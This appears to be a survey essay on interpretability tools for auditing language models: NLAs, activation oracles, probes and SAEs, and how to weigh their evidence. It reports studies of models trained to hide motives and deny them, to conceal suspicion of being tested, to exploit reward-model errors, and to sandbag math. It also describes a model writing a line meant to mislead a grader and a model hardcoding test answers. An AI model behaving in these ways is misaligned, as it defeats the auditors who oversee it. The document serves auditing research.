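Denamganaï provides experimental support for the distinction between identifying and explaining. The study took real conversations and wrote a short, true account of each, along with close copies in which one or two details were false. A judge model then read an NLA explanation and ranked the accounts. To allow for accounts that are easy to guess, Denamganaï repeated the test with shuffled explanations and calculated

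gain = (score − score with shuffled explanations) / (perfect score − score with shuffled explanations)

The gains for Qwen were 58–74% when the judge only had to work out which conversation an account described. The gain fell to 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when the judge had to tell the true account from its close copies. The same judge gained 92–100% when it was given the transcript instead of the explanation. The explanations were good enough to identify a conversation, but they left out or garbled most of the details needed to tell which account of it was true.

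In another experiment, on the model's own processing, Denamganaï added hints to multiple-choice questions and ran the model with and without them to find out when a hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on examples labelled by whether the hint had caused the answer, while the NLA had to mention the hint unprompted. Still, the result shows that an explanation can reconstruct an activation well and omit relevant information that the activation contains.

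### Editing an explanation to change the model's behavior

An NLA can also help with the kind of test that Šekrst and Geld call for. Its reconstructor turns any text into an activation, so researchers can edit an explanation and find the direction in activation space that corresponds to the edit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyme. They gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

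Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

They then added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break, with a strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Steering worked roughly 50% of the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, but some lines became incoherent. One ended with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding anything related to mice might make a model write "mouse", whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one. The NLA explanations mentioned the reward, although the model never did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often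 than before, and more often than when they steered in a random direction. Neither "reward" nor "penalty" is a number, so the edit can't have worked by promoting a word in the answer.

Both experiments are evidence against the charge that NLA explanations only identify activations, because a change in the text correctly predicted a change in behavior. A high reconstruction score alone could not have shown this. Šekrst and Geld accept that the reward experiment connects the state to the model's choice, but they question whether the NLA had found a belief about rewards. A representation of the instructions, or a tendency toward certain outputs, would respond to the same steering.

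The rhyme experiment shows that adding a "mouse" direction to an activation can produce a mouse rhyme, but it is weaker evidence that the original activation held a plan to write "rabbit". A stricter test is to replace the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did consistently produce "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, using an NLA at the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the Opus NLA may have been at the wrong layer. The reward result depends on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

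Šekrst and Geld suggest making this procedure a routine check. An auditor would edit a claim about what the model is doing and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt activation didn't change, the claim would remain unverified. If it did, the auditor would steer the model with the difference between the two activations and see whether its behavior changed as the claim predicted. Judging by Dingeto's audit of Qwen, few claims about specific facts would pass the first step. Claims about a model's thinking might do better or worse, since neither that audit nor Anthropic's deletion test covered them.

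## What do expressive methods find that simpler ones miss?

A verbalizer that gets most details wrong could still be worth using if it leads an auditor to something other tools would have missed. The usual defense of expressive methods is that they cover more of what a model represents, which makes up for their extra errors. To test this, researchers need models with a secret the researchers already know, and a comparison with simpler tools, including the simplest, talking to the model and reading what it writes.

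### A hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden tendency to give answers that reward models score highly. A reward model scores a language model's responses during training, in place of human raters, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. This version of Haiku was first trained on invented documents about a study that listed 52 such mistakes, including a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to recommending a doctor. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

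An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the auditor. It could talk to the target and, in some runs, also search the training data or read activations with an SAE or an NLA. To win, it had to establish that the target knew its odd habits were documented reward-model errors, not just list the habits.

Agents with an NLA found this root cause without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply, and found explanations describing the choice as an instance of "known reward model biases". SAEs did not reliably raise the success rate in any combination of tools. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, which is an expected gap for a rare concept. In earlier work, SAEs had helped only when researchers trained them on data that included the invented documents. Here, both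 the SAE and the NLA were trained on generic text.

The comparison wasn't quite even, though. The verbalizer started as a copy of the target, so it had already learned about the Oxford study, just as the oracle built on Qwen had already learned about Tiananmen Square. It might have mentioned reward models because of what it had learned and not because of anything in the activation. However, NLAs that read a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, did not mention reward models, although they often named particular biases. If they too started as copies of the target, a verbalizer that relied only on what it had learned should have mentioned reward models at either layer.

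*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides further evidence. The researchers trained NLAs on four ordinary models, then applied them unchanged to twelve copies fine-tuned to play Taboo, so the verbalizers could not have learned the secret words in training. The explanations included the secret word at 14–27% of positions, though at some of these the verbalizer may have inferred it from hints in the text.

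The later layer also gave a false negative. An auditor who had read only that layer would have found some strange preferences but no sign of the motive behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the earlier layer because previous research on this model had found a reward-model feature there, but auditors of a new model won't have such research to guide them.

NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but they helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to the motive behind it. NLAs added nothing when agents could search just the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, because a search for "reward model" found those documents almost immediately. The grading also slightly favored NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier rubric to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, so an explanation that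 mentioned known reward-model biases could count as a success without independent confirmation. This was reasonable because the explanations were correct, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model couldn't know that.

### Suspicion that the model never writes down

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured test awareness in 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. Their measure flags a transcript if any of 50 sampled NLA explanations refers to an evaluation. The NLA had flagged 4% of ordinary Claude Code sessions, and they used that rate as an approximate noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote down any suspicion. The model wrote down suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

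The noise floor is very rough. It comes from two sessions out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% means little. The use of 50 explanations per transcript also makes the percentages hard to interpret. If each explanation mentions an evaluation with probability q, independently of the others, the share of transcripts flagged is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

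This is about 5% when q is 0.1% and about 22% when q is 0.5%, so a small change in how often explanations mention evaluations can look like a large change in awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their choice of 50 tokens arbitrary and recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

Their results from steering and from more realistic prompts are comparisons of this kind. Steering changed the measure in the expected direction on all six evaluations they sampled, including two sets of exam questions on which the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. They also had Claude rewrite prompts to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11 rewritten evaluations.

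A simpler approach would be to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA. Asking can prompt the model to draw conclusions from the whole transcript that it hadn't drawn while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. Both concerns are plausible, but a verbalizer can draw new conclusions too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also accept that a linear probe might be just as good at detecting awareness of an evaluation that the model doesn't put in writing.

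### A model that marks what it takes for a test

The comparisons show that the NLA's text tracks something related to being tested, but they don't show how often it is right about individual transcripts. To measure that, researchers would need to know whether the model took each prompt for a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* explains why the usual labels don't reveal this. Asking the model changes its input. The source of a prompt is also unreliable, because a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes test models with jailbreaks.

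How often models write that they suspect an evaluation can be misleading even about whether they are getting better at recognizing one. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude models about interactions afterwards, Opus 4.6 recognized evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

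To solve this, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to a reply whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained it to keep the symbol, and any mention of evaluation, out of its written reasoning. The presence or absence of § in the final reply labels each prompt with the model's own judgment.

How often the symbol appears depends strongly on what the system prompt says about evaluation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of replies normally and in 94.3% when the system prompt said the model was under evaluation. When the system prompt said it was not, the rate was below 1% on all 14 datasets tested. Without such statements, the symbol mostly marks exam-style questions. It appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2% of replies to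 scenarios that test whether agents misbehave. So although the symbol is a good label for exam questions, it is a poor one for the kind of suspicion that the blackmail test might arouse.

The researchers used the labels to compare three types of readout. One of them, the Jacobian lens, converts an activation into scores for words using the later layers' average response to small changes. An auditor can then check whether words about evaluation score higher than words about deployment. They fitted every method to the original Qwen model, so none could learn what § meant, and they read activations from before the symbol appeared. These AUROCs are for the best version of each method at the most informative position, just before the model starts reasoning.

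| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (built to study test awareness) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (built to study test awareness) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of the methods was reliable, and the most expressive, the activation oracle, had the lowest median. It did best on EvalAwareBench but was barely better than guessing on real conversations, where the simpler methods did well. Even these figures are inflated, because the researchers picked the best of ten probes, 22 versions of the lens and 18 versions of the oracle by their results on the same data. When they switched off the oracle's training and again picked the best of 18 versions, the median was still 0.580, so training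 it to read activations had added only about 0.05.

The researchers did not test NLAs, so we don't know whether the method that found so much unwritten awareness in Opus 4.6 would do better here. We also don't know how much information about the coming § these activations contain. A probe trained directly on the § labels would give a better idea of what the other methods missed.

### Knowledge that a model does not report

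Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, report a clearer advantage for NLAs. They looked for things a model can infer but doesn't report when asked. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, excerpts from old books, and essays in English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's era, or the essay writer's native language. They then asked the same questions with the document replaced by NLA explanations of a few activations from it. Qwen answered more accurately from the explanations than from the document with almost all of the 32 question wordings they tried.

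Earlier verbalizers had done no better than a model that read the text, so this is a real improvement, but it doesn't prove that the activations were essential. An NLA learns to describe texts freely, whereas a chat assistant gets little practice at guessing who wrote something. The same training with the text in place of the activation might have produced equally good guesses. Claude Opus 4.8 was also much more accurate than Qwen when it simply read the documents. An auditor with access to a more capable model might therefore not need an NLA for such questions, but this option doesn't exist when auditing the most capable model available.

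NLAs did less well at explaining mistakes. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen a series of 30 exam questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. They counted Qwen as misled if it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the mark, and as not misled if it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge then tried to distinguish these cases using an NLA explanation of the activation at the last square. None of Bazzani and Mossing's improvements to the NLA raised the score, nor did training beyond the first 100 of 500 steps.

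They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in different circumstances. But in Denamganaï's experiment with hints, a linear probe detected such information in activations whose NLA explanations omitted it. The two results came from different models and hints, so they may not conflict.

What an NLA finds also depends on which layers it reads. Bazzani and Mossing trained their standard NLA on layer 24, but it recovered several secret words more reliably from an earlier layer's activations. An NLA that read 28 layers at once did better on these words, which suggests that reading more layers could help with failures like the one on the Haiku model.

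Compute also limits how many tokens these methods can cover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of w neighboring tokens and explaining the average. If a signal is present at only one of those tokens, averaging reduces it to 1/w of its original strength. Secret words, which mostly showed up at the start of a reply, became harder to find as w grew. But when Qwen had made up a record because a tool was broken, signs that it represented the record as fake appeared throughout the made-up passage. Averaging made those signs easier to find until w exceeded the length of the passage.

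More training doesn't necessarily help an auditor. Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 steps. Scores for dating old books and for naming the method behind a math answer later fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the NLA replaced this information with details more useful for rebuilding the activation. Recovery of secret words improved for most of the training, so no single stopping point was best for every test.

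They also tried to reduce false claims directly. For 50 extra steps, Claude Opus 4.8 gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9 for the accuracy of its checkable claims, and they added this to the usual reward:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² + β(s − 5)/4

With the constant β, the new term accounted for about half of the variation in the reward. The NLA's claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and it found hidden information about as well as before. But it less often mentioned concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. Lek and colleagues had warned of this risk, since a judge that checks explanations against the text is likely to treat a concept that isn't there as an error. When Bazzani and Mossing applied the supervision throughout training instead, the NLA avoided errors by becoming vague.

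### What the transcript already shows

Many audits begin with a transcript in which a model did something strange, and the auditor wants to know why. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading activations helps explain such behavior. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations and investigates it by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function because its parameters were named "max" and "min". It made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

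They turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behavior. In true claims, the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and in false ones by at most 15. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The table shows AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

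| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA made Gemini's much worse. More tool calls, more tokens per call and different instructions didn't help Opus 4.8 either.

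The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case from an earlier run, Gemma recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. None of the NLA explanations distinguished models that generate text from those that don't, so the predictor correctly lowered its probability for the claim from 50% to 25%. In another case, Gemma had copied the channel name "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The explanations mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter.

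The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but a judge found explicit statements that one caused the other for only three of 479 true claims. The judge also found weaker clues, but adding those clues to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUROC by just 0.001. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that NLAs identify a state without explaining it. An NLA can describe many more concepts than a probe can, but a list of concepts doesn't show which of them caused the behavior.

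CHIVE is a hard test for tools that read activations, because the causes it studies are always in the prompt, where the predictor can see them. The Haiku model's motive, however, was not in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues make the same distinction. They note that a trait implanted by fine-tuning tends to show up as something out of place, such as a secret word that nobody has mentioned, while a natural behavior usually depends on something in the prompt. They couldn't let the predictor edit prompts or activations, because that would have amounted to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore doesn't apply to steering with edited explanations, which has provided some of the best evidence for NLAs.

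Karvonen and colleagues also questioned whether verbalizers are needed to generate hypotheses. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' main examples, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied, which led the researchers to find faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1 included the right one among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six. Three other examples from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper were at least as easy to guess overall.

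This weakens the claim that only an NLA could have suggested these explanations. The NLA still had some use, because a list of five guesses doesn't show which to pursue, and here the NLA pointed to one that could be checked against the training data. The descriptions also came from people who knew the answers, which may have made the causes easier to guess even though the descriptions left them out.

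### When more prompting works better

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests tools on a wider range of hidden behaviors than the Haiku experiment. It uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russian interests or flattering the user. Half learned their behavior from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. All were then trained not to confess. For half of the models, this training used only examples of good concealment, and for the rest it also penalized confessions.

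The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and, in 12 of the 13 setups, use one extra tool. It made ten guesses about the hidden behavior and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best setups never looked inside the model:

- Having the model continue plain text, without the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
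- Having it write the user's messages raised success to 53.2%.
- Putting the first words of a reply in its mouth raised success to 51.6%.

In each of these setups, another language model wrote a large batch of varied prompts and returned all the results. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The agent often neglected them, and it never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available. The gains therefore came as much from how the tools were set up as from the techniques themselves.

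Among the five tools that used the model's internals, activation oracles and one form of steering did best, each beating chat on eight of the 14 behaviors. SAEs and the logit lens, which converts activations directly into likely next words, helped little. This is some evidence that a more expressive readout finds more. For example, when a group of models was biased against AI regulation, chat alone revealed the bias in one of 16 runs, SAEs in eight, and oracles in 14, but two of the batch-prompting tools revealed it in 15.

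But the oracle was at a disadvantage. The agent could give the batch-prompting tools a hint about what to look for, but the oracle always answered the same question about the same 50 generic prompts. The agent couldn't ask its own questions, and the ability to do so is the main reason to use an oracle instead of a fixed readout. AuditBench also predates the NLA paper and doesn't include NLAs. Its results are a good reason to try extensive prompting first, but they are weaker evidence of how much a well-used verbalizer could add.

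The agent also sometimes failed to use the evidence a tool gave it. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The SAE returned features about the input and output of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Because of it, a low success rate can reflect how the auditor used a tool as well as the tool's coverage.

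### Do planted traits resemble natural ones?

Whether the internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on invented documents and examples of concealment, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models whose training had also penalized confessions. The Haiku model in the NLA experiment had also learned about its motive from invented documents, so it may have been an unusually easy target.

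The comparison is complicated because some training methods may simply produce stronger behavior, which is easier to find. To control for this, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small models, each with one of three harmless traits: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same trait showed it about equally often. Then they tested how easily an activation oracle, steering and two lenses could reveal the trait from unrelated prompts.

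The results varied widely, and the ranking of training methods changed from trait to trait. Most consistently, traits were harder to find when the training was more realistic. In one method, the researchers worked the trait into the original model's own training data, a large set of preferred and rejected responses, and repeated that stage of training. The oracle identified the trait in 10.8% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% across all the trained models.

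They also trained 96 "students" on text written by models that had been trained to have a trait or instructed to act as if they did. The oracle's success rate on students of the trained models was 16.3%. The researchers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning data is stylistically unnatural and leaves an obvious trace, which students don't pick up because they learn from a model's normal writing. Steering and the lenses also did worse on students, so the problem isn't specific to expressive methods. SAEs gave little usable signal, so they weren't a simpler alternative.

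Most of the oracle's successes also required a reference model without the trait, so that it could read the difference between the two models' activations. Auditors of a frontier model may not have such a reference. However, the models tested had about one billion parameters and harmless traits, and Szablewski and colleagues did not test NLAs. Larger models might represent a hidden motive more explicitly, making it easier to read.

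One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' examples suggests that expressive methods do find things simpler ones miss. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program. It used one anyway and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". The NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader. Nobody had planted this motive, so it is closer to what auditors hope to find than a planted preference for chocolate is, but there is also no known answer to check the explanation against.

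## How should an auditor weigh findings that conflict?

Suppose an NLA explanation describes a model as hiding a goal from its user, while a probe for lying gives the same reply an ordinary score. Knowing which tool is better in general won't settle the matter. The auditor needs to know how often each tool would give this result if the model had a hidden goal, and how often it would give the same result if the model had none. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio:

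likelihood ratio = P(report | property present) / P(report | property absent)

A ratio above 1 makes the property more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. Bayes' rule combines the reports:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for one report × ratio for the other

Odds express a probability p as p/(1 − p). The prior odds represent what the auditor believed before using either tool.

### A worked example

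Suppose the auditor starts with a 5% probability that the model has a hidden goal, or odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that the probe has the same error rates as the axial transformer on the enterprise tier of the bird-labs organism, where it flagged 94% of lies and 2% of honest answers. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.94/0.02 = 47. The absence of a flag is also evidence, with a ratio of 0.06/0.98, or about 0.06.

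If the verbalizer mentions a hidden goal for 60% of the models that have one and 30% of those that don't, a mention has a likelihood ratio of 2, and no mention has a ratio of 0.40/0.70, or about 0.57. These rates are invented, but NLAs make enough false claims for a high false-positive rate to be plausible.

| Verbalizer | Probe | Posterior odds | Probability of a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | Flag | 1/19 × 47 | 71% |
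| Mention | Not used | 1/19 × 2 | 10% |
| Mention | Flag | 1/19 × 2 × 47 | 83% |
| No mention | Flag | 1/19 × 0.57 × 47 | 59% |
| Mention | No flag | 1/19 × 2 × 0.06 | 0.6% |

When the verbalizer mentions a goal and the probe doesn't flag the reply, the probability falls well below its starting value. The probe counts for more because it has lower error rates, and the calculation doesn't penalize the verbalizer for being a language model. If the error rates were swapped, the verbalizer would count for more.

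The probe loses this advantage on the organism's free tier, where it flagged only 2% of the denials at the same threshold. The lack of a flag now has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.98 = 1, so it doesn't change the probability, and the verbalizer's mention brings the estimate back to about 10%. An auditor who doesn't know which customers trigger the goal has to average over both cases. If there is an even chance that the goal is active in the conversation, the probe's expected recall is 48%, and a mention without a flag gives a probability of about 5%, the same as the auditor's starting estimate.

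On the free tier, the two tools' findings may not conflict. The probe's result is about whether this reply is a lie, while the verbalizer's text is about whether the model has a goal at all. The denial may be true of the persona that free customers talk to, even if the model has a goal.

The answer also depends heavily on the prior, which is often little more than a guess. A flag from the same probe raises the probability to 32% if the auditor starts at 1%, and to 92% if the auditor starts at 20%. An audit report is more useful if it states the likelihood ratio, because readers can then apply their own priors.

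### Rates have to come from similar cases

The 94% recall comes from the organism whose lies were easiest to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran an activation oracle from Transluce on the denials of all eight organisms. The oracle answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the assistant had responded truthfully, and its score was the probability it gave to "No". The table shows the share of lies each tool detected at a threshold allowing 2% false positives.

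| Hidden behavior | Axial probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional cloud company | 94% | 99% |
| Steers users toward animal welfare | 50% | 42% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 48% | 92% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 42% | 13% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 37% | 31% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 25% | 88% |
| Promotes itself over other assistants | 17% | 44% |
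| Gets math questions wrong on purpose | 5% | 6% |

An auditor of an unfamiliar model doesn't know which row applies. The probe's recall averages 40% over the eight behaviors, so the lack of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. In the worked example, a mention without a flag then gives a probability of about 6%, ten times the earlier figure. Using the rate from the easiest case would have made the auditor far too confident that the model was harmless.

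These results don't settle which tool an auditor should believe in general. The oracle is much better on assumptions about gender, and the probe is better on flattery. The oracle's average is higher, at 52%, but it read all 64 layers at every position, while the probe read six layers of the final exchange. The oracle also did this well only because the researchers used its probabilities. On five of the eight organisms, it typically rated lies as less than 50% likely to be untruthful, so its most likely answer would have been that they were truthful.

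Sample size also matters. Two percent of the organism's 434 honest answers is about eight false alarms, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 0.8% to 3.6%. Across that range, the probability that a flag in the worked example is correct could fall from 86% to 58%.

If nobody has measured a verbalizer's false-positive rate, the auditor can calculate how low it would need to be to support a given conclusion. Raising the probability that a property is present from 5% to 50% requires a likelihood ratio of 19. With a hit rate of 60%, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.60/19, or 3.2%. Raising the probability to 95% requires a ratio of 361 and a false-positive rate below 0.17%. If a tool raises no false alarms in n cases, its true false-positive rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.17% would therefore take about 1,800 models or transcripts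 known to lack the property, far more than collections of model organisms contain.

### Can an oracle supply its own confidence?

An auditor would need fewer of these measurements if oracles could attach a reliable probability to their answers. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested several ways of getting one from models that hide a secret word in the game of Taboo. They combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts and three wordings of the question, which gave 6,000 answers from each of four oracles. They then sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

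calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here bin b holds n_b of the n answers. An oracle that was always 98% confident but right 40% of the time would have an error of 58 percentage points. The AUROC in the table measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Both columns give the range over the four oracles.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error (points) | AUROC |
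|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the 20 candidate words | 7.8–13.1 | 0.922–0.959 |
| Share of 20 sampled answers that agree | 5.7–17.7 | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the answer's own tokens | 3.7–25.5 | 0.666–0.905 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 6.9–42.5 | 0.635–0.813 |
| Agreement between ten runs of a slower sampling method | 26.3–50.4 | 0.652–0.858 |
| Stability when the inserted activation is weaker or stronger | 40.4–64.9 | 0.495–0.763 |
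| How often the slower method accepts a proposed change | 51.6–77.0 | 0.487–0.601 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 56.2–78.3 | 0.404–0.531 |

Asking an oracle how confident it was did not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another reported slightly higher confidence when it was wrong (98.9% on average) than when it was right (97.6%).

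Forcing the oracle to choose between the 20 words worked best, and it also raised accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%. Nearly all of the wrong free-text answers named none of the candidates and instead gave words like "secret" or "password". When the oracles had to choose, they picked the right word in 32–48% of those cases. Much of the error therefore came from letting the oracles write anything, which the auditor can prevent without changing the oracle. But the auditor needs a list of candidates, which is rarely available when the question is what a model might be hiding.

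When the auditor has no list, Torrielli and colleagues recommend sampling the answer repeatedly. The auditor must also choose a sampling temperature, which controls how varied the answers are and so how often they agree. The best temperature differed between oracles, but five known secret words were usually enough to find a good one.

Their attempts to correct the scores afterwards show how easily rates fail to transfer. A correction fitted on a random half of the answers brought almost every method's error close to zero, even for the worthless written number. It only captured how often the oracle was right overall. With this random split, the corrected number for one oracle was off by 0.7 points. When they fitted the correction on ten secret words and tested it on the other ten, the number was off by 22 points, although the task, the oracle and the type of secret were the same.

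For an auditor, the larger gap is that every target in this experiment had a secret. The results measure how far to trust the word an oracle names when the model is hiding one, but not how often an oracle would name a word when the model is hiding nothing. An oracle given a forced choice always names a word. The false-positive rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and it has to be measured on models without a secret. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* suggests training oracles to express uncertainty, which might help with this too.

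### Leading questions

An oracle's answer can come from the question itself. When an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian without any cue from the researchers. If they had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, it could have guessed "yes" because the question contained the idea. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to unprompted text.

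An auditor can weigh conflicting findings by their likelihood ratios. Suppose an oracle answers "yes" to a leading question in 80% of the cases where the property is present and 40% of those where it is absent. The ratio is 2, which raises a 5% prior to about 10%. Now suppose an NLA mentions the property unprompted in 10% of the cases where it is present and 0.5% of those where it is absent. The ratio is 20, which raises the same prior to 51%. The NLA misses the property far more often than the oracle does, but its mentions are stronger evidence. If the NLA doesn't mention the property, the probability falls only to 4.5%, while a "no" from the oracle lowers it to 1.7%.

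Real oracles are sensitive to wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers to answer questions, and simple rewordings shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. One rewording changed the question from why the assistant had given an answer to whether ethical concern was the reason. When asked to explain a reply about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up rationale about a memorable brand name. These oracles were trained on one narrow set of questions, so better ones may be steadier.

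Unprompted text loses its advantage if the auditor searches enough of it. If each explanation has a 0.5% chance of containing a false mention, 200 independent explanations have a 63% chance of containing at least one. The false-alarm rate also has to cover every other alarming theme the auditor would have noticed, such as deception or sabotage.

An auditor who needs to ask a question can avoid suggesting the answer by offering equally plausible alternatives. "Is the user Russian?" has an unknown rate of false "yes" answers. If the auditor instead asks which of 20 languages the target associates with the user, a random guess would be right about one time in 20, and running the same question without activations would reveal any bias toward Russian.

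### Reports that share their errors

Multiplying likelihood ratios assumes that the reports are independent once we know whether the property is present. Among models with no hidden goal, for example, a false alarm from the verbalizer must not make a false alarm from the probe any more likely. Suppose two verbalizers each have the rates from the worked example, a hit rate t of 60% and a false-positive rate f of 30%, and that their reports have a correlation of ρ within each group of models. If both mention a goal, the combined ratio is

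[t² + ρt(1 − t)] / [f² + ρf(1 − f)]

If the two verbalizers are uncorrelated, their combined likelihood ratio is 4, which raises a 5% prior to 17%. With a correlation of 0.5, the ratio is about 2.5, and the prior rises to 11%. With a correlation of 1, the ratio is 2, the same as for one verbalizer, so the second adds no evidence.

Tools from the same family of models are likely to make correlated errors. The NLA for Opus 4.6 started as a copy of Opus 4.6 and learned its style from summaries by Opus 4.5, and Haiku 4.5 checked its claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report strong agreement between NLA explanations and features from SAEs, a very different method. This agreement is weaker evidence if related models wrote the feature labels and judged the matches, because such models may read the same thing into ambiguous text. Agreement is also easier to reach than it sounds, because NLA claims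 are often more specific than the broad concepts that features capture.

Hollinsworth and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that activation oracles, because they share so much machinery with the model they read, lack a probe's immunity to collusion. A target trying to deceive its auditors might then produce activations that the oracle describes misleadingly.

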